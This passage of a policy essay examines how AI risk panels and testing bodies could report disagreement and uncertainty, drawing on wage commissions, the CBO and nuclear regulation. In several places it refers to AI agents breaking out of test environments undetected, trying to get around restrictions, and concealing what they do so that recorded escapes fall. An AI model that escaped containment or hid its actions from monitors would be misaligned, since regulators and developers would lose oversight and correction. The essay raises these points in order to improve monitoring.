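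Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel smooths over disagreement and doesn't explain how it treats minority views. They also note that the panel names its donors, three governments and a private fund, but not the amounts they gave, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They add that this is not evidence of capture. Their sharpest criticism is that the panel relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them, even though it warns that developers assess their own products.

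One of their questions was whether governments could edit the AI panel's findings, as they can edit the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which they approve line by line. The September announcement has since stated that the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, but it does not mention minority views.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and both draw on much of the same research. Agreement between them is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent panels would be.

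A panel could easily record dissent by asking each member privately for an estimate and publishing the spread. Members might be asked, for example, "How likely is it that an agent will break out of a developer's test environment next year and stay undetected for a week?" If the middle half of their answers ran from 5 to 60 per cent, legislators would learn more from that range than from a sentence on which everyone could agree. The members at each end could add a paragraph of reasons. Forecasting panels already collect estimates and publish the spread, but they lack a mandate from governments.

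### Borrowing from wage commissions and budget offices

**Bargaining** carries over only in part from the minimum wage to frontier AI. The two sides of the Low Pay Commission can compromise because both will be back next year. Nobody comparable represents the people an AI catastrophe would kill, and a side that lost out couldn't recover the loss in a later round. Bargaining over the probability of catastrophe would also be pointless, since a figure halfway between 0.1 and 25 per cent would reflect compromise rather than evidence. The sides can instead negotiate procedure, such as which tests count, who picks the auditor, and who gets the logs when two teams disagree. The White House accord was a negotiation of this sort, but only the companies and the administration took part.

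Published ranges would work well for frontier AI when they cover quantities that someone can observe. CBO gives a likely range for the minimum wage's effect on jobs, and the NRC learned after 1978 to show the uncertainty in its estimates. A testing body could publish ranges for how often AI agents try to get around restrictions, or how much faster a novice works with a model's help. A published range for extinction risk would repeat the Reactor Safety Study's mistake of understating uncertainty, with much less data.

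Data that all sides accept may matter most. Economists who disagree about the effects of the minimum wage use the same payroll counts, while AI evaluators mostly work from whatever a single developer has shown them. A common record of incidents, sessions and test results, open to approved researchers on equal terms, would let rival teams find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how to interpret them.

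Unlike CAISI, CBO works for Congress, whose leaders appoint its director for a four-year term, so a president can't order it to stop publishing. Congress could set up an AI testing office the same way, or at least require CAISI to send its results to committees of both parties. Congress could still close such an office, as it did in 1995 by defunding its Office of Technology Assessment, even though that office's board was split evenly between the parties.

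Of the commission's methods, **yearly trial and error** is the least suited to frontier AI. Regulators can't use it to learn about catastrophes, only about small, frequent failures. If agents try to escape in one test run out of 10,000, for example, a developer can change the training, run the tests again and see whether the rate falls.

Even records of small failures could mislead. The UN panel warns that current training can lead agents to conceal what they do, a problem that labour economists don't have with payrolls. Recorded escapes might fall because the agents had improved or because they had become better at hiding. Before relaxing a limit because of such a fall, a regulator should plant test violations and count how many the developer's monitors catch.
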